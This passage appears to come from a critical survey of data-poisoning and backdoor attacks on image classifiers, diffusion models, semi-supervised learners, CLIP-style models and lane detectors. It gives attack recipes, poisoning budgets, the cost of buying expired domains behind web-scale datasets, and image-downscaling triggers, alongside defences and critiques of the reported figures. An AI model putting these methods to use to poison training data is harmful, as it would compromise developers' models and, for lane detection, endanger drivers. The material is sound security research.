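It starts from the observation that few training images lie near the boundary between two classes, so few clean examples hold that boundary in place. Let z be an image's features, and let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average features of two classes. The image lies in the "ambiguous boundary band" between them if

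|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

The expression measures how far z is from the midpoint of the two averages, along the line joining them. A small ε gives a thin band.

Feng and colleagues state the attacker's goal as finding a trigger φ that pulls the features of the poisoned images toward the average of the target class t:

minimise over φ: Σ ‖F(τ(xᵢ; φ)) − μₜ‖²

where τ(xᵢ; φ) is image i with the trigger. This resembles the idea behind Narcissus. The algorithm they actually run minimises something else, the average distance between the features of different triggered images:

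minimise over φ: average of ‖F(τ(xᵢ; φ)) − F(τ(xⱼ; φ))‖ over pairs of images i and j

The target class doesn't appear in this formula. The trigger makes cats, trucks and birds look alike to the network. Feng and colleagues argue that the shared features land between the classes, inside the band, because they compute the trigger on a mixture of classes. They describe it as an advantage that the features don't collapse onto any one class, which contradicts their stated goal. The second formula suggests why so few images might be enough. If all triggered images have nearly the same features, a network that learns a label for five of them will probably give that label to the rest.

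Their theoretical case uses influence functions to estimate how far the poisoned images shift the model's parameters:

Δθ ≈ −(η/N) H⁻¹ Σ ∇L

The sum is over the poisoned examples, N is the size of the training set, η is a step size and H describes how sharply the loss on clean data curves around its minimum. A relabelled image in the band has a large gradient and few clean neighbours whose gradients offset it. Feng and colleagues report that such an image shifts the parameters about ten times as far as an image deep inside a class.

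From this they derive that, with k poisoned images, the share of the band that the model fails to assign to the target class shrinks exponentially in k, while clean accuracy falls only in proportion to k/N. The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the final classifier is linear, that few clean images lie near a boundary, and that the loss curves upward in every direction from its minimum, which is generally not true of deep networks. It also assumes that each poisoned image acts independently of the others and, on average, pushes the boundary the attacker's way. This last assumption is much of what the proof is meant to establish.

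The exponential is also less powerful than it sounds, because the proof requires the combined push of the k images to exceed the width of the band. Each image's push shrinks in proportion to 1/N under the influence formula, so an attacker would need ten times as many images to cross a band of the same width in a dataset ten times as large. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect that five images will be enough regardless of dataset size.

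The further result that the triggered features lie in the band assumes that their centre is roughly midway between every pair of classes. The algorithm's objective function does not guarantee this.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. Feng and colleagues tested six network designs on three datasets, with correct and incorrect labels and three levels of attacker knowledge, for 108 combinations in total. The attack's success rate fell below 90 percent in only two, at 87.4 and 88.1 percent. Both were correctly labelled attacks on transformer-based networks that the attacker knew nothing about. With 5 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, they measured 99 percent success for Eminence and 39 percent for Narcissus. Eminence is less subtle in one respect, since it blends its pattern into the image as Blended does. Its success was modest at a mixing strength of 0.05 and approached 100 percent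 as the strength rose to 0.2.

The paper claims that clean accuracy drops by less than 0.5 percent, but on Tiny-ImageNet the convolutional networks lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points. According to the proposition, ten images in 100,000 should do almost no harm, so either the theory misses something or the clean and poisoned models differed in some other way. The main results also lack a success rate for the same trigger on an unpoisoned model. A trigger that makes all images look alike could cause even an unpoisoned model to classify most of them the same way, so it's hard to know how much the five images contribute.

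Feng and colleagues also list the lowest poisoning rate at which each of ten attacks exceeds 90 percent success. The rate is 7 percent for BadNets and Blended, 0.4 percent for the label-consistent attack, 0.05 percent for Narcissus and at most 0.01 percent for Eminence. The BadNets figure is far too high for an attack with false labels. Zeng and colleagues achieved 88 percent success by poisoning 0.05 percent of CIFAR-10, and Turner and colleagues found the attack very effective at a poisoning rate of 0.15 percent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had much weaker results with BadNets but still achieved 89 percent success at a poisoning rate of 0.86 percent.

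Differences in training and trigger strength can change such minimums greatly, but the 7 percent figure may simply come from Zeng and colleagues, whose correctly labelled versions of BadNets and Blended passed 90 percent at exactly that share of CIFAR-10. If so, the list gives a clean-label result for two attacks that it marks as unable to use clean labels. Either way, Eminence's advantage over BadNets is probably between 5 and 100 times, not the 700 times that the list implies. Its advantage over Narcissus, the strongest earlier attack listed, is fivefold.

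### Optimised triggers for image generators

*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) applies trigger optimisation to diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The trigger, a faint pattern added to the starting noise, makes the backdoored model produce an image the attacker has chosen. Truong and Le compute a trigger that already steers the clean model toward something close to that image, so the poisoning has less to change. On CIFAR-10 they report more than 85 percent success at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, where earlier attacks typically needed 10 percent. Their attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model, so a low rate matters less than it would to someone who doesn't control the training. The more useful gain may be speed. Planting the backdoor took 3 to 5 epochs at a rate of 5 percent, compared with at least 30 for earlier methods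 at a rate of 10 percent.

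## Poisoning unlabelled and web-scraped images

Many developers now train on scraped images that nobody has labelled. The share of the data an attacker must poison depends heavily on whether the images have captions. In captioned data, 300 poisoned examples among 3 million (0.01 percent) can plant a backdoor, while published attacks on uncaptioned images have mostly needed between 0.1 and 1 percent of the data.

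### How a wrong label spreads

In semi-supervised learning, the developer labels a few images and adds a large pool of unlabelled ones. The model first learns from the labelled images, then guesses a label for each unlabelled image. Training treats its confident guesses as real labels. In the UDA method, a guess counts as confident once the model gives it a probability of 0.95. Labels therefore spread from the labelled images to similar ones, then to images similar to those. FixMatch, another such method, classifies about 95 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, although researchers typically keep the labels of only 40 or 250 training images.

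Carlini's 2021 attack uses this spreading to make the model misclassify one chosen image. Suppose the attacker wants a particular photograph of a frog, x\*, to be classified as an airplane. Adding the photograph to the pool achieves nothing, because the model will probably guess "frog". The attack instead works as follows:

1. The attacker finds one image x′ in the labelled set that really is an airplane.
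2. The attacker makes a chain of blends between the two pictures. Each blend is x_α = (1 − α)x′ + αx\*, where α runs from 0 (the airplane) to 1 (the frog).
3. The attacker adds the whole chain to the unlabelled pool.
4. During training, the model learns that x′ is an airplane and guesses the same label for the nearest blend, which looks almost identical.
5. Training on that guess makes the model confident about the next blend, and so on until the label reaches the frog.

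Carlini recorded the model's guesses during one training run, and they followed this order. The model recognised the airplane end of the chain after about ten epochs and gave the target the wrong label at around epoch 80.

The blends have to be close enough together for the label to pass from one to the next. Carlini spaced them with the density

ρ(α) = 1.5 − α

which places them three times as densely at the source end as at the target end. The total density between 0 and 1 is 1, so with a budget of B images, the number with α between p and q is about

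B × [1.5(q − p) − (q² − p²)/2]

Poisoning 0.1 percent of the unlabelled images in CIFAR-10 takes about 50 images. Under the formula, about 31 of them fall in the first half of the chain, including 7 in the first tenth, and 3 fall in the last tenth.

Carlini chose the density 1.5 − α after testing eleven options. With 0.1 percent of the unlabelled images poisoned, it succeeded in seven of eight trials, while even spacing succeeded in four. A density of (1 − α)², which leaves few blends near the target, never succeeded, because the label spread only about nine tenths of the way to the target. Picking the best of eleven densities from eight trials each involves some luck. At 0.5 percent the choice hardly mattered, since every one succeeded at least six times.

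### How often the attack worked

The next table shows how many of eight trials succeeded, first with 0.1 percent of the unlabelled images poisoned and then with 0.5 percent. MixMatch is a third semi-supervised method. SVHN contains pictures of house numbers, and STL-10 has 1,000 labelled images and 100,000 unlabelled ones.

| Dataset | Images at 0.1% | MixMatch, 0.1% → 0.5% | UDA, 0.1% → 0.5% | FixMatch, 0.1% → 0.5% |
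|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 50 | 5 → 8 | 5 → 8 | 7 → 8 |
| SVHN | about 600 | 4 → 5 | 5 → 6 | 7 → 8 |
| STL-10 | about 100 | 4 → 7 | – | 6 → 8 |

Across all the settings, the attack succeeded 67 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent and 91 percent of the time at 0.5 percent. Each average is fairly reliable because it comes from 64 trained models, but the results for individual settings are not. For example, five successes in eight trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 25 to 90 percent.

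A larger experiment covered every pairing of 40 source images with 40 targets, for 1,600 models. To save time, Carlini removed half of the unlabelled images and trained for a quarter as long. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.1 percent, which now meant about 25 images, and the success rate fell to 51 percent. The attack succeeded 85 percent of the time for some wrong labels, such as "bird" or "cat", but only 25 percent of the time for "horse". Some source images worked with almost any target and others with hardly any, and Carlini found no way to predict which.

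All these tests assume that the attacker knows at least one image in the labelled set, but someone posting pictures online usually won't. Without that knowledge, the attacker can still start the chain at a picture of an airplane, but the model may not label that airplane correctly. Often a blend in the middle of the chain looked like a third class, and both ends then took that label. Carlini partly fixed this by adding chains that linked the source to several more images. At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, the attack then produced the intended label in 24 of 48 trials and made the model misclassify the target in all 48.

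### Accuracy and vulnerability

More accurate semi-supervised methods were easier to poison. With 250 labels and 0.2 percent of the unlabelled images poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. It rarely succeeded against four older methods, which reached only about 60 percent accuracy. When Carlini weakened the three recent methods by shortening training and slightly shrinking the network, the attack's success rate fell with their accuracy. Carlini suggests that better methods learn more from unlabelled images, including the poisoned ones.

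This finding about methods doesn't mean that a more accurate model is always at greater risk. Labelling more images can also raise accuracy, and it often reduced the risk. When the number of CIFAR-10 labels rose from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight, though those on FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

The weakened methods are also imperfect evidence. The wrong label takes many epochs to spread along the chain, so shorter training could stop the attack regardless of the model's accuracy. Carlini developed the attack mainly on recent methods, which could make it work better on them, although he thought this unlikely because the attack is so simple.

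### Two defences against the chain

The first defence looks for the blended images. Any three images in the chain lie on a straight line in pixel space, which almost never happens by chance, and a simple search found them in under ten minutes. Grouping similar images and deleting the largest group also removed the poison. But an attacker can evade the straight-line search by making the intermediate images with an image generator. When Carlini did this, the attack still succeeded in nine of ten trials at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. Small shifts or colour changes could defeat the grouping.

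The second defence watches how guesses change during training. An ordinary image is influenced a little by many others, whereas each link in the chain depends mostly on its neighbours. Let dₖ(u) be the change in the model's prediction for image u after epoch k. The defence compares pairs of images with a score that is essentially

Σₖ ‖dₖ(u) − dₖ₊₁(v)‖²

The score is low if v repeats u's changes one epoch later. Its average over an image's five closest matches was about 0.02 for clean CIFAR-10 images and below 0.0002 for every poisoned image, so the two groups did not overlap. When the attack failed, the defence still found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1 percent of the clean ones. Most of the clean images that came close to being flagged were near-duplicates, which a developer can do without.

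The developer has to train twice, first to find the poison and then again without it. Carlini did not test the defence against an attacker who knew about it, and expected later attacks to defeat it.

### When the caption serves as the label

Models such as CLIP learn from images paired with captions from the web. One network turns each image into a list of features and another does the same for each caption. Training pulls the features of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, an approach called contrastive learning. For image i in a batch, with image features uᵢ and caption features vⱼ, the loss is

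−ln [ exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(s(uᵢ, vⱼ)/T) ]

where s measures similarity and T is an adjustable number that sets how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. A second term does the same for each caption. To classify a new picture, the model compares it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

An attacker who posts both picture and caption can therefore do something very like a dirty-label attack. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) paired a target picture with various captions that contained the wrong class name. The captions varied so that the model could more easily change the features of the one picture than those of every caption. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in Conceptual Captions (CC3M), or 0.0001 percent, the model chose the intended label from 1,000 classes 40 percent of the time.

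One backdoor attack gave different images captions from the target class and added a small patch covering about half a percent of each image. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01 percent of the training data, the backdoor worked about half the time.

Carlini and Terzis also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed, an experiment that was missing for ordinary image classifiers. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs (a poisoning rate of 0.6 percent) or 3 million (0.01 percent). With 75 poisoned pairs, it stayed strong up to a million pairs in the dataset and then weakened. They measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the features of triggered images became, because measuring success rates would have required training far more models.

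This resembles the language-model results, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. But the number needed isn't quite constant, as the test with 75 pairs shows. Targeted poisoning fits the pattern less well. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, poisoning 15 pairs succeeded only 20 percent of the time, half the rate achieved by poisoning three pairs in CC3M. Model size also mattered, as the backdoor never took hold in a network with 1 million parameters but always did in one with 30 million.

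### CLIP attacks since 2025

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, repeated the patch attack on CC3M with other triggers and a second network. Many of the dataset's links no longer worked, so they had only 2.3 million image-caption pairs. Their attack success rates are below.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Share | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
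|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, no trigger | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Patch, false captions | about 230 | 0.01% | 100% | – |
| Patch, false captions | about 2,300 | 0.1% | – | 99.8% |
| Patch, correct captions | about 1,600 | 0.07% | 95% | 19% |
| Blended | about 2,300 | 0.1% | 76% | 96% |
| Slight warping of the image | about 2,300 | 0.1% | 84% | 12% |

The patch succeeded every time on ResNet-50 at a poisoning rate of 0.01 percent, compared with about half the time in Carlini and Terzis's 2021 experiments on the same type of network. The captions may explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues wrote theirs from templates like those used to classify test images, while Carlini and Terzis reused captions already in the dataset.

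The 0.01 percent result doesn't hold for every attack. When the captions were correct, the attacker needed about seven times as many pairs on ResNet-50, and even then the attack mostly failed on ViT-B/16, a transformer. The poisoned pairs were also easy to find in many of these tests, because such rare examples stood out from their neighbours in the model's features.

Huang and colleagues found what may be an accidental backdoor while searching the unpoisoned CC3M dataset for outliers. The dataset contains 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which make up about 0.03 percent of it. The researchers then searched for a pattern that would make a model give that caption's label to any image. They recovered cake-like patterns from their own model and from a published one trained on a larger dataset, with success rates of 92 and 99 percent. The patterns' resemblance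 to the cake is stronger evidence of a backdoor than the high success rates, because the search was designed to find patterns that force this label and might find one even in a model without a backdoor.

Attackers can also put triggers in the text. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), 50 to 75 poisoned examples in CC3M were enough to put the attacker's intended result among the model's top five more than 80 percent of the time. That is about 0.002 percent of the training set, if it had all 3 million pairs.

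Studies of backdoor removal often use much more poisoned data. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs, or 0.3 percent, while fine-tuning an already trained CLIP model. A method that removes that backdoor may not have been tested against one created by hiding 300 pairs in the original training data. *BadCLIP++* (2026) calls attackers who only poison data more realistic than those who train and publish the model, because developers can't thoroughly clean such large datasets.

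### Images without captions

Self-supervised learning can also work without captions. In the most common methods, the model learns to produce similar features for two random crops of the same image. The developer later uses labelled images to train a small classifier on these features. The attacker can influence only the features, so the attack depends on triggered images having features close to those of the target class.

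In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021), the attacker adds a patch only to images of the target class. The patch looks much the same in every image, so the model easily learns to detect it and associate it with that class. The researchers poisoned about 650 images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which is 0.5 percent of the dataset but half of the target class.

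When all 5,000 test images had the patch, the classifier wrongly assigned an average of 461 to the target class with the training method MoCo v2, 830 with MSF and 1,442 with BYOL, compared with about 13 to 23 for clean models. The backdoor therefore worked, but unreliably, with success rates of roughly 9, 17 and 29 percent. For MoCo v2, poisoning the entire class raised the count to 1,683. With about 65 poisoned images, or 0.05 percent of the training data, the effect almost disappeared.

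On the full ImageNet, Saha and colleagues poisoned every Rottweiler image, 0.1 percent of the data. The classifier then labelled 1,013 patched test images as Rottweilers, up from 52 for a clean model. That is about 2 percent of the 50,000 test images, though they describe the result as a success. Many other patched images were classified as similar breeds, which might still suit an attacker who only wanted the label "dog".

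The attack had little effect on methods that do not train a model to represent two crops of an image similarly, such as those that learn by solving jigsaws of an image or filling in missing parts. Training a new model to imitate the poisoned one on clean images removed most of the backdoor. With a clean set a quarter the size of the original, the average number of images misclassified as the target class, such as Rottweiler, fell from 1,683 to 38, and accuracy on clean images fell by about 5 percentage points.

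Later attacks were designed to connect the trigger more strongly with the target class. The CTRL attack, introduced in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022), replaces the patch with a faint pattern that survives cropping. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, paste an object from the target class and a trigger into the same background picture. They place the two so that one random crop is likely to contain only the object and the other only the trigger. Training then pulls the trigger's features directly toward the object's.

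Saha and colleagues had found that their attack failed when the trigger appeared in only one of the two views. The results are probably compatible, because both views in that test still showed the object, so the model could match them without using the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their own attack succeeded 96 percent of the time with 0.5 percent of the images poisoned and only three reference pictures of the target class. PoisonedEncoder, an earlier attack that also combines images, succeeded 77 percent of the time, CTRL 29 percent and the attack by Saha and colleagues 5.5 percent. On a dataset of pets, Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded only 72 percent of the time. Restricting the two crops to nearby parts of the image weakened the attack but also made the features less useful.

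Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, re-tested six attacks on image-only contrastive learning under common conditions and got less favourable results, with low success rates and poor transfer between datasets and network designs. The attack by Zhang and colleagues and PoisonedEncoder both depended heavily on knowing what the developer would later use the features for, which someone posting pictures online is unlikely to know. CTRL was sensitive to both the dataset and the training method. Two newer attacks, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, held up better across datasets and training methods.

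Even when the attacks failed to produce the intended label, triggered images had unusually similar features. Dai and colleagues propose using this as a watermark. The owner of a dataset could add a few triggered images before publishing it, then check whether somebody else's model groups new triggered images together.

### The price of reaching a web-scale dataset

The survey by Grosse and colleagues could not measure how much public data one attacker controls. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) worked out what it would cost to control some of that data.

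Many large image datasets are published as lists of web links with captions, because distributing the pictures themselves would take too much storage or raise copyright problems. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years later, and some of the domain names expire in the meantime. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose what its links return, and the dataset's maintainers may have no way to notice.

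At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, by buying the cheapest suitable domains for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent, or about 200,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed. In PubFig, from 2010, 6.5 percent of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7 percent in LAION-400M. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its 747 million captioned images for $1,000, because collecting them had taken nearly a year.

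The share of a dataset that an attacker could poison for $1,000 is well above what the CLIP attacks need, but below the 0.5 percent used in most of the image-only experiments. For most of the large captioned datasets, it would also be below the 0.1 percent used in Carlini's semi-supervised attack.

An attacker who buys a domain controls the pictures but not the captions, which are fixed in the published list. The attacks by Carlini and Terzis assumed control of both, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing only the pictures would work. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they found images on purchasable domains whose captions already contained the desired word, and replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025 percent of the dataset) with the target picture. The trained model gave the intended wrong label for six of ten targets. A similar attack made a filter for explicit images reject nine of ten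 harmless pictures. All twenty attacks shared a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The attacks also targeted chosen pictures rather than using a trigger, so the test does not show that an attacker could create a working backdoor for $60.

The researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and counted requests, without serving poisoned images to anyone. The counts showed that people were downloading LAION-400M at least 10 times a month and CC3M at least 29 times. The researchers also looked for signs that such an attack had already happened and found none. The one suspicious domain in CC3M belonged to a speculator whose site returned advertisements.

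After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, published a cryptographic hash for each image. This short fingerprint changes if the image file changes at all. The researchers also added an option to the most popular download tool to discard images whose hashes don't match the published ones.

The check blocks this attack but also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a developer who turned on the check would lose about two thirds of the dataset. LAION's maintainers made the hashes optional, and three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no hashes.

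The prices and link counts are now more than three years old, and more links have stopped working since, as Huang and colleagues found when they downloaded CC3M. Developers who download these lists are protected only if the maintainers published hashes and the developers check them. Even then, a matching hash only proves that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainers collected it, so a picture that was already poisoned at that point will still match.

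## Lane detection with traffic cones as the trigger

A lane detector takes a picture from a car's front camera and returns each lane boundary as a list of points. An attacker has to move these boundaries because the detector has no class label like "dog" to replace with "airplane". Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild*, with traffic cones as the trigger. They poisoned few enough images for Grosse and colleagues to list the attack among their low-budget exceptions.

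Han and colleagues tested four detectors that find lane lines in different ways. SCNN classifies each pixel as on or off a lane boundary. UltraFast selects the most likely position for a line in each row of the image, PolyLaneNet fits a polynomial curve, and LaneATT adjusts a set of candidate lines. The attacker doesn't know which method the victim will use, but all four learn from the same kind of annotated image, so one set of false annotations can mislead any of them.

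### Two cones and a false line

The trigger is two traffic cones close together, one upright and one fallen over, in the neighbouring lane near the boundary. Cones are common on roads, so drivers and developers have little reason to suspect them. But Han and colleagues found no such arrangement in the driving datasets they inspected, so the clean data contain no counterexamples to the backdoor.

In their first attack, the equivalent of a dirty-label attack, Han and colleagues pasted the cones into randomly chosen training images and redrew one lane boundary so that it veered into the next lane. They poisoned 20 to 100 (0.55 to 2.76 percent) of the 3,626 training images in TuSimple, a collection of highway pictures.

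### A picture that changes when it shrinks

The second attack is a clean-annotation attack that exploits how training programs routinely shrink camera images, which are usually larger than the detector's input. Common shrinking methods compute each pixel of the small image mainly from a few pixels of the large one. An attacker who alters those few pixels can control the small image while barely changing the large one.

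Suppose the attacker wants the model to see left bends as right bends:

1. The attacker takes a picture of a right bend, with its correct annotation.
2. The attacker takes a second picture, of a left bend, and adds the cones to it.
3. The attacker computes an altered version of the first picture. The objective adds two distances and makes the total as small as possible. One is the distance between the altered picture and the original right bend at full size. The other is the distance between the altered picture after shrinking and the left bend with cones.
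4. The victim's program shrinks the altered picture, and the model trains on a left bend with cones that has the annotation of a right bend.

Someone who checks the full-size picture sees a right bend, correct lines and no cones.

Han and colleagues don't say how many images they poisoned in total. For each direction, they selected "100 left-turn and 100 right-turn images" and replaced originals with poisoned versions. If they poisoned all 200, the rate was 5.5 percent, well over the 3 percent limit. But each poisoned image needs one left bend and one right bend, so 200 source images would most naturally make 100 poisoned ones, or 2.76 percent, which fits the paper's claim of "less than 3%".

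The attacker must also know how the victim shrinks its images. Han and colleagues reply that only a few methods are in common use, so an attacker could prepare poison for each and include them all. This would quickly use up a small poisoning budget, because the poison must also match the size of the shrunken image, and the four detectors use four different sizes. At 100 images per size, covering all four would take 400 images, or 11 percent of TuSimple. The claim that the poison works whatever detector the victim chooses is therefore much stronger for the first attack.

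### How far the lanes moved

Han and colleagues measured the damage with a new metric, the rotation angle. Let u be the arrow from the car's position to the midpoint between the far ends of its lane's two true boundaries, and let v be the same arrow for the predicted boundaries. The rotation angle is

α = arccos[ (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ]

An angle α of zero means the detector sends the car in the right direction. Han and colleagues object that the usual metric, the share of predicted points that lie close to the true line, can give a harmless error and a dangerous one the same score. But they calculate α from positions in the camera image, so it is not the angle by which the car would actually turn.

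The table shows the first attack's results on images with the cones. The last two columns come from another version of the same paper and use the point-counting metric. They give the gap, in percentage points, between a poisoned model's accuracy on clean images and its accuracy on triggered ones.

| Detector | Angle, clean model | Angle, 20 poisoned images | Angle, 100 poisoned images | Accuracy gap, 20 images | Accuracy gap, 100 images |
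|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° | 6.8 | 21.6 |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° | 24.0 | 27.6 |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° | 14.1 | 21.5 |

The angle, averaged over the five budgets, ranged from 18.5 degrees for UltraFast to 25.7 degrees for LaneATT. On images without cones, the poisoned models' angles stayed below 3 degrees, about the same as those of clean models.

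Poisoning 20 images produced nearly as large an angle as poisoning 100, except on UltraFast. The difference between the two budgets was larger when measured by point counts. On SCNN, 20 images produced less than a third of the accuracy gap that 100 did. UltraFast had the smallest angles but the largest accuracy gaps, possibly because the angle depends only on the far ends of the car's own lane. A line that goes wrong only near its end can produce a large angle while most of its points are still correct.

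The second attack produced angles of 21 to 35 degrees across the four detectors and both directions. Han and colleagues tested it with only one number of poisoned images, so there is no evidence that it works with 20.

Each of these angles is an average over only 50 triggered images, with no measure of spread. An average of 24 degrees could mean that every image was off by about 24 degrees, or that half were off by 48 and the rest were correct. Han and colleagues looked through the test images for the second attack and found that it had worked on most of them.

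### Where the 96 percent comes from

The paper's introduction claims a success rate of about 96 percent with less than 3 percent of the data poisoned. None of the tables contains that number, and the appendix seems to contradict it.

The two versions of the paper define success differently, which is probably the explanation. In one, a triggered image counts as a success if its worst-affected boundary loses at least a set fraction of its accuracy. The formula in the other effectively includes all the boundaries. Han and colleagues describe the resulting success rates as very low, but argue that this is misleading because the attack moves only the lane the car is in. They replace the metric with the angle.

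The 96 percent figure most likely comes from the more lenient definition. Even under that definition, it depends on the chosen threshold, so it is not comparable with the success rates of attacks on classifiers.

The point counts allow a rough check. If a picture has four boundaries and the attack completely ruins one, accuracy should fall by about a quarter, or 24 points. With 100 poisoned images, the measured gaps were 20 to 28 points, so the backdoor probably worked on most triggered images, though these figures can't confirm 96 percent.

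### Vehicles and defences

Han and colleagues also tried the attacks on a small unmanned ground vehicle and on a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software, in a parking area and on an ordinary road. In one test, the ground vehicle detected a right bend as a left one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. The paper presents these tests through example pictures and videos, without counting successes and failures. The tests show that real cones can trigger a backdoor planted with cones pasted into the training images, but not how reliably.

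Two well-known defences, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, look for signs of a backdoor in the classes a model predicts, so they don't apply to a lane detector. Han and colleagues tried two others:

- Fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active and then trains the model further. Against the first attack on SCNN, removing 400 of the 1,024 neurons in one layer cut clean accuracy from 94 to 78 percent. Accuracy on triggered images fell too, from 70 to 63 percent, so the backdoor had survived.
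- Median filtering smooths a picture to remove whatever an attacker has hidden for the shrinking step. In the example Han and colleagues show for the second attack, the cones were still there afterwards.

Han and colleagues suggest that developers choose the shrinking method at random or use a more complicated one. This could stop the second attack but not the first, which doesn't rely on shrinking. They concede that a developer could also catch the second attack by looking at the shrunken pictures, but point out that shrinking and training usually run as one program, so whoever checks the data will probably look only at the originals.

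### Changing views and weather

A trigger that needs two cones in a particular pose and place is unlikely to appear by accident. The same precision makes it fragile, because the cones look different from another angle or in the rain. *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024) retested the cone attack with the trigger moved, the viewpoint changed, and sunlight, shadow, rain or snow added, and found that the attack's success often dropped sharply.

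That paper's own attack, BadLANE, replaces the cones with a scatter of mud-coloured pixels that has no fixed shape, so the backdoor does not depend on one exact appearance. The researchers also prepared the trigger for different weather and lighting. They rejected rotation angle as a metric and went back to counting lane points. In their main experiments, they poisoned 10 percent of the images, more than three times the limit Grosse and colleagues had in mind, and they ran additional tests at 1 and 3 percent.

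*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents DBALD, a method that uses an image generator to paint a patch of mud or a cone into each training picture so that it blends into the scene. DBALD measures how strongly each part of the road affects a surrogate detector's loss and places the trigger in the most sensitive spot. The attack can make lanes disappear, rotate them by 9 degrees or shift them sideways by 60 pixels.

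At a 10 percent poisoning rate on LaneATT, DBALD averaged 76 percent success on CULane, a dataset of mostly urban driving. Liao and colleagues' version of the cone attack averaged 64 percent, and their version of BadLANE averaged 55 percent. On TuSimple's simpler highway scenes, all three scored between 89 and 91 percent, so better triggers seem to matter mainly on cluttered streets.

Liao and colleagues then varied the poisoning rate on CULane. The success rates below appear to be for the mud trigger and the sideways shift, because the figures at 10 percent match that experiment. The success rate for this attack is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wants them, not the share of pictures.

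| Poisoning rate | LaneATT | RESA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 64% | 68% |
| 3% | 72% | 75% |
| 5% | 74% | 75% |
| 10% | 74% | 77% |
| 15% | 73% | 76% |

Poisoning 1 percent of the training data produces most of the effect, and poisoning more than 3 percent adds little. At 1 percent, the model's clean accuracy was no lower than an unpoisoned model's.

It is unclear how many images make up that 1 percent. Liao and colleagues say 177, but they also list about 88,000 training images for CULane, 1 percent of which would be 880. Perhaps they trained on a fifth of the dataset. If they used all of it, the true rate was 0.2 percent, and the attack would be considerably more efficient than it appears from the table.

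The result with mud may not carry over to cones. Liao and colleagues found no mud-like textures in the clean data, but they did find 129 images with cone-like shapes. A cone backdoor trained with 177 poisoned images would therefore have 129 potential counterexamples, unless the attacker's cone looked clearly different from ordinary ones.

DBALD also assumes that the attacker has the training data and knows which detector the victim will use. Knowing the detector helped only modestly on RESA, where the sideways shift succeeded 77 percent of the time with trigger positions computed for RESA, 71 percent with positions computed for LaneATT, and 69 percent with random positions. An attacker who guesses the wrong detector therefore loses most of the benefit of careful placement, but the attack still succeeds nearly as often.

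On CULane's night-time pictures, the mud trigger's success rate against LaneATT fell from 75 to 67 percent, while the cone's fell only from 74 to 70. Success fell further on real roads, to 57 percent on 100 pictures of cones that Liao and colleagues took in four closed-road settings by day and night. When they edited those pictures to add rain, blur or objects blocking the view, the rate dropped to between 45 and 49 percent. They call these drops slight, although the largest is about a fifth of the attack's success rate. The supplement to *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2026) reports 62 percent success on 50 photographs of real mud.

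Defences did little better here than against the original cones. Training the poisoned LaneATT on clean data for another 50 epochs lowered the success rate of the sideways shift from 74 to 64 percent. Pruning lowered it to 16 percent, but only after clean accuracy had fallen from 74 to 21 percent. Liao and colleagues also asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 poisoned pictures, and it flagged 6 percent of the cones and 3 percent of the mud patches. This is not surprising, since cones are a normal sight on roads. The lane annotations are the more obvious thing to check, because a 60-pixel shift puts the drawn lines visibly beside the painted ones.

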